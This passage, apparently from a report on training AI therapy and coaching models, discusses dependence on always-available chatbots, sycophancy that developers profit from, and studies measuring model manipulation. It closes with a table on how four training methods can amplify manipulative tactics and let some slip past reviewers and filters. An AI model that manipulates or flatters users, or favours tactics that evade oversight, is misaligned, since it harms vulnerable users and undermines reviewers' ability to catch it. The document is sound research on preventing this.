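Practitioners work within arrangements that limit the damage their habits can do. A supervisor may question a therapist's approach, and a licensing board can stop someone from practicing. Appointments last about an hour, and treatment normally ends. Training a model on session transcripts teaches it what practitioners say under these arrangements, but doesn't put the model under them.

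A therapist might often tell a client, "Bring that to me, and we'll work through it together." In weekly therapy this is a kind offer, and the client still has to manage alone until the next appointment. Suppose the client has 14 upsetting moments a week, takes two to therapy and copes with 12 alone. If a chatbot available at all hours made the same offer, the client might bring it 12 and cope with only two alone, getting one-sixth as much practice at managing without help. The psychologist Dominic Candido worried that Therabot's 24-hour access could lead to this kind of dependence.

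The figures are invented, and constant access could help some people through a crisis before their next appointment. But better imitation wouldn't solve the problem, because the therapist's reply was a good one for weekly sessions. The developer has to decide separately how often clients can talk to the model and when the course should end. Developers may be reluctant to set such limits. Yang and colleagues note that developers tend to benefit when sycophantic models keep users engaged, while users are the most likely to be harmed.

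Supervision could in some respects be better for an AI than for a human. A supervisor may hear only the therapist's own account of a session, whereas staff in the Therabot trial read every message. If they find a bad habit, the developer can correct it for all clients at once, but every client is exposed to it until then. When a licensing board suspends one therapist, that therapist's clients can turn to others, but withdrawing a popular chatbot could end support for everyone who relies on it on the same day.

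### Comparing the four methods

Reviewers can't tell how manipulative a model is just by counting suspicious phrases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Most of them probably discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, while the others read information cards. How often the model used manipulative cues didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behavior. A coach who rarely manipulates people could therefore still do a lot of harm.

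Testing an AI coach on tasks unlike coaching may not help either, so its developer needs tests that resemble coaching. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, ranked six leading models by how often they manipulated in each of six environments, from negotiation to agentic workflows. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055, so the most manipulative model in one environment could easily be among the least manipulative in another.

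The table compares the four training methods using this evidence and the experiments in earlier sections. "Argued" marks conclusions from reasoning or invented examples, "proved" marks mathematical results that depend on their assumptions, and "measured" marks experimental results.

| Method | Source of manipulation | Does training amplify it? | Could reviewers recognize it? | Strength of evidence |
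|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Practitioners' sessions, general text or a wrongly inferred goal | Argued: not by design, if clients' reactions stay out of the data | Argued: often, because most tactics are familiar human ones. Measured: AI reviewers miss some | Measured: moderate for sycophancy in small models. Argued only: wrongly inferred goals |
| Expert approval | Tactics that impress the expert | Proved: no incentive for multi-step tactics under MONA. Argued: single-step tactics can spread | Argued: only if the expert isn't fooled too | Measured: good in simple tasks, but not with real clients over months |
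| Selected demonstrations | Tactics in the recordings that raise the score | Proved: by a limited factor in one round. Measured: repeated rounds can make it common | Argued: about as well as with imitation at first, less well if the score favors subtle tactics | Measured: moderate, with simulated users |
| Outcome optimization | Any tactic that raises the outcome measure, including new ones | Measured: yes, when simulated users supply the ratings. Argued: less with independent delayed outcomes | Measured: filters catch some tactics, but training can favor others | Measured: strong for immediate ratings. Mostly argued: delayed outcomes |
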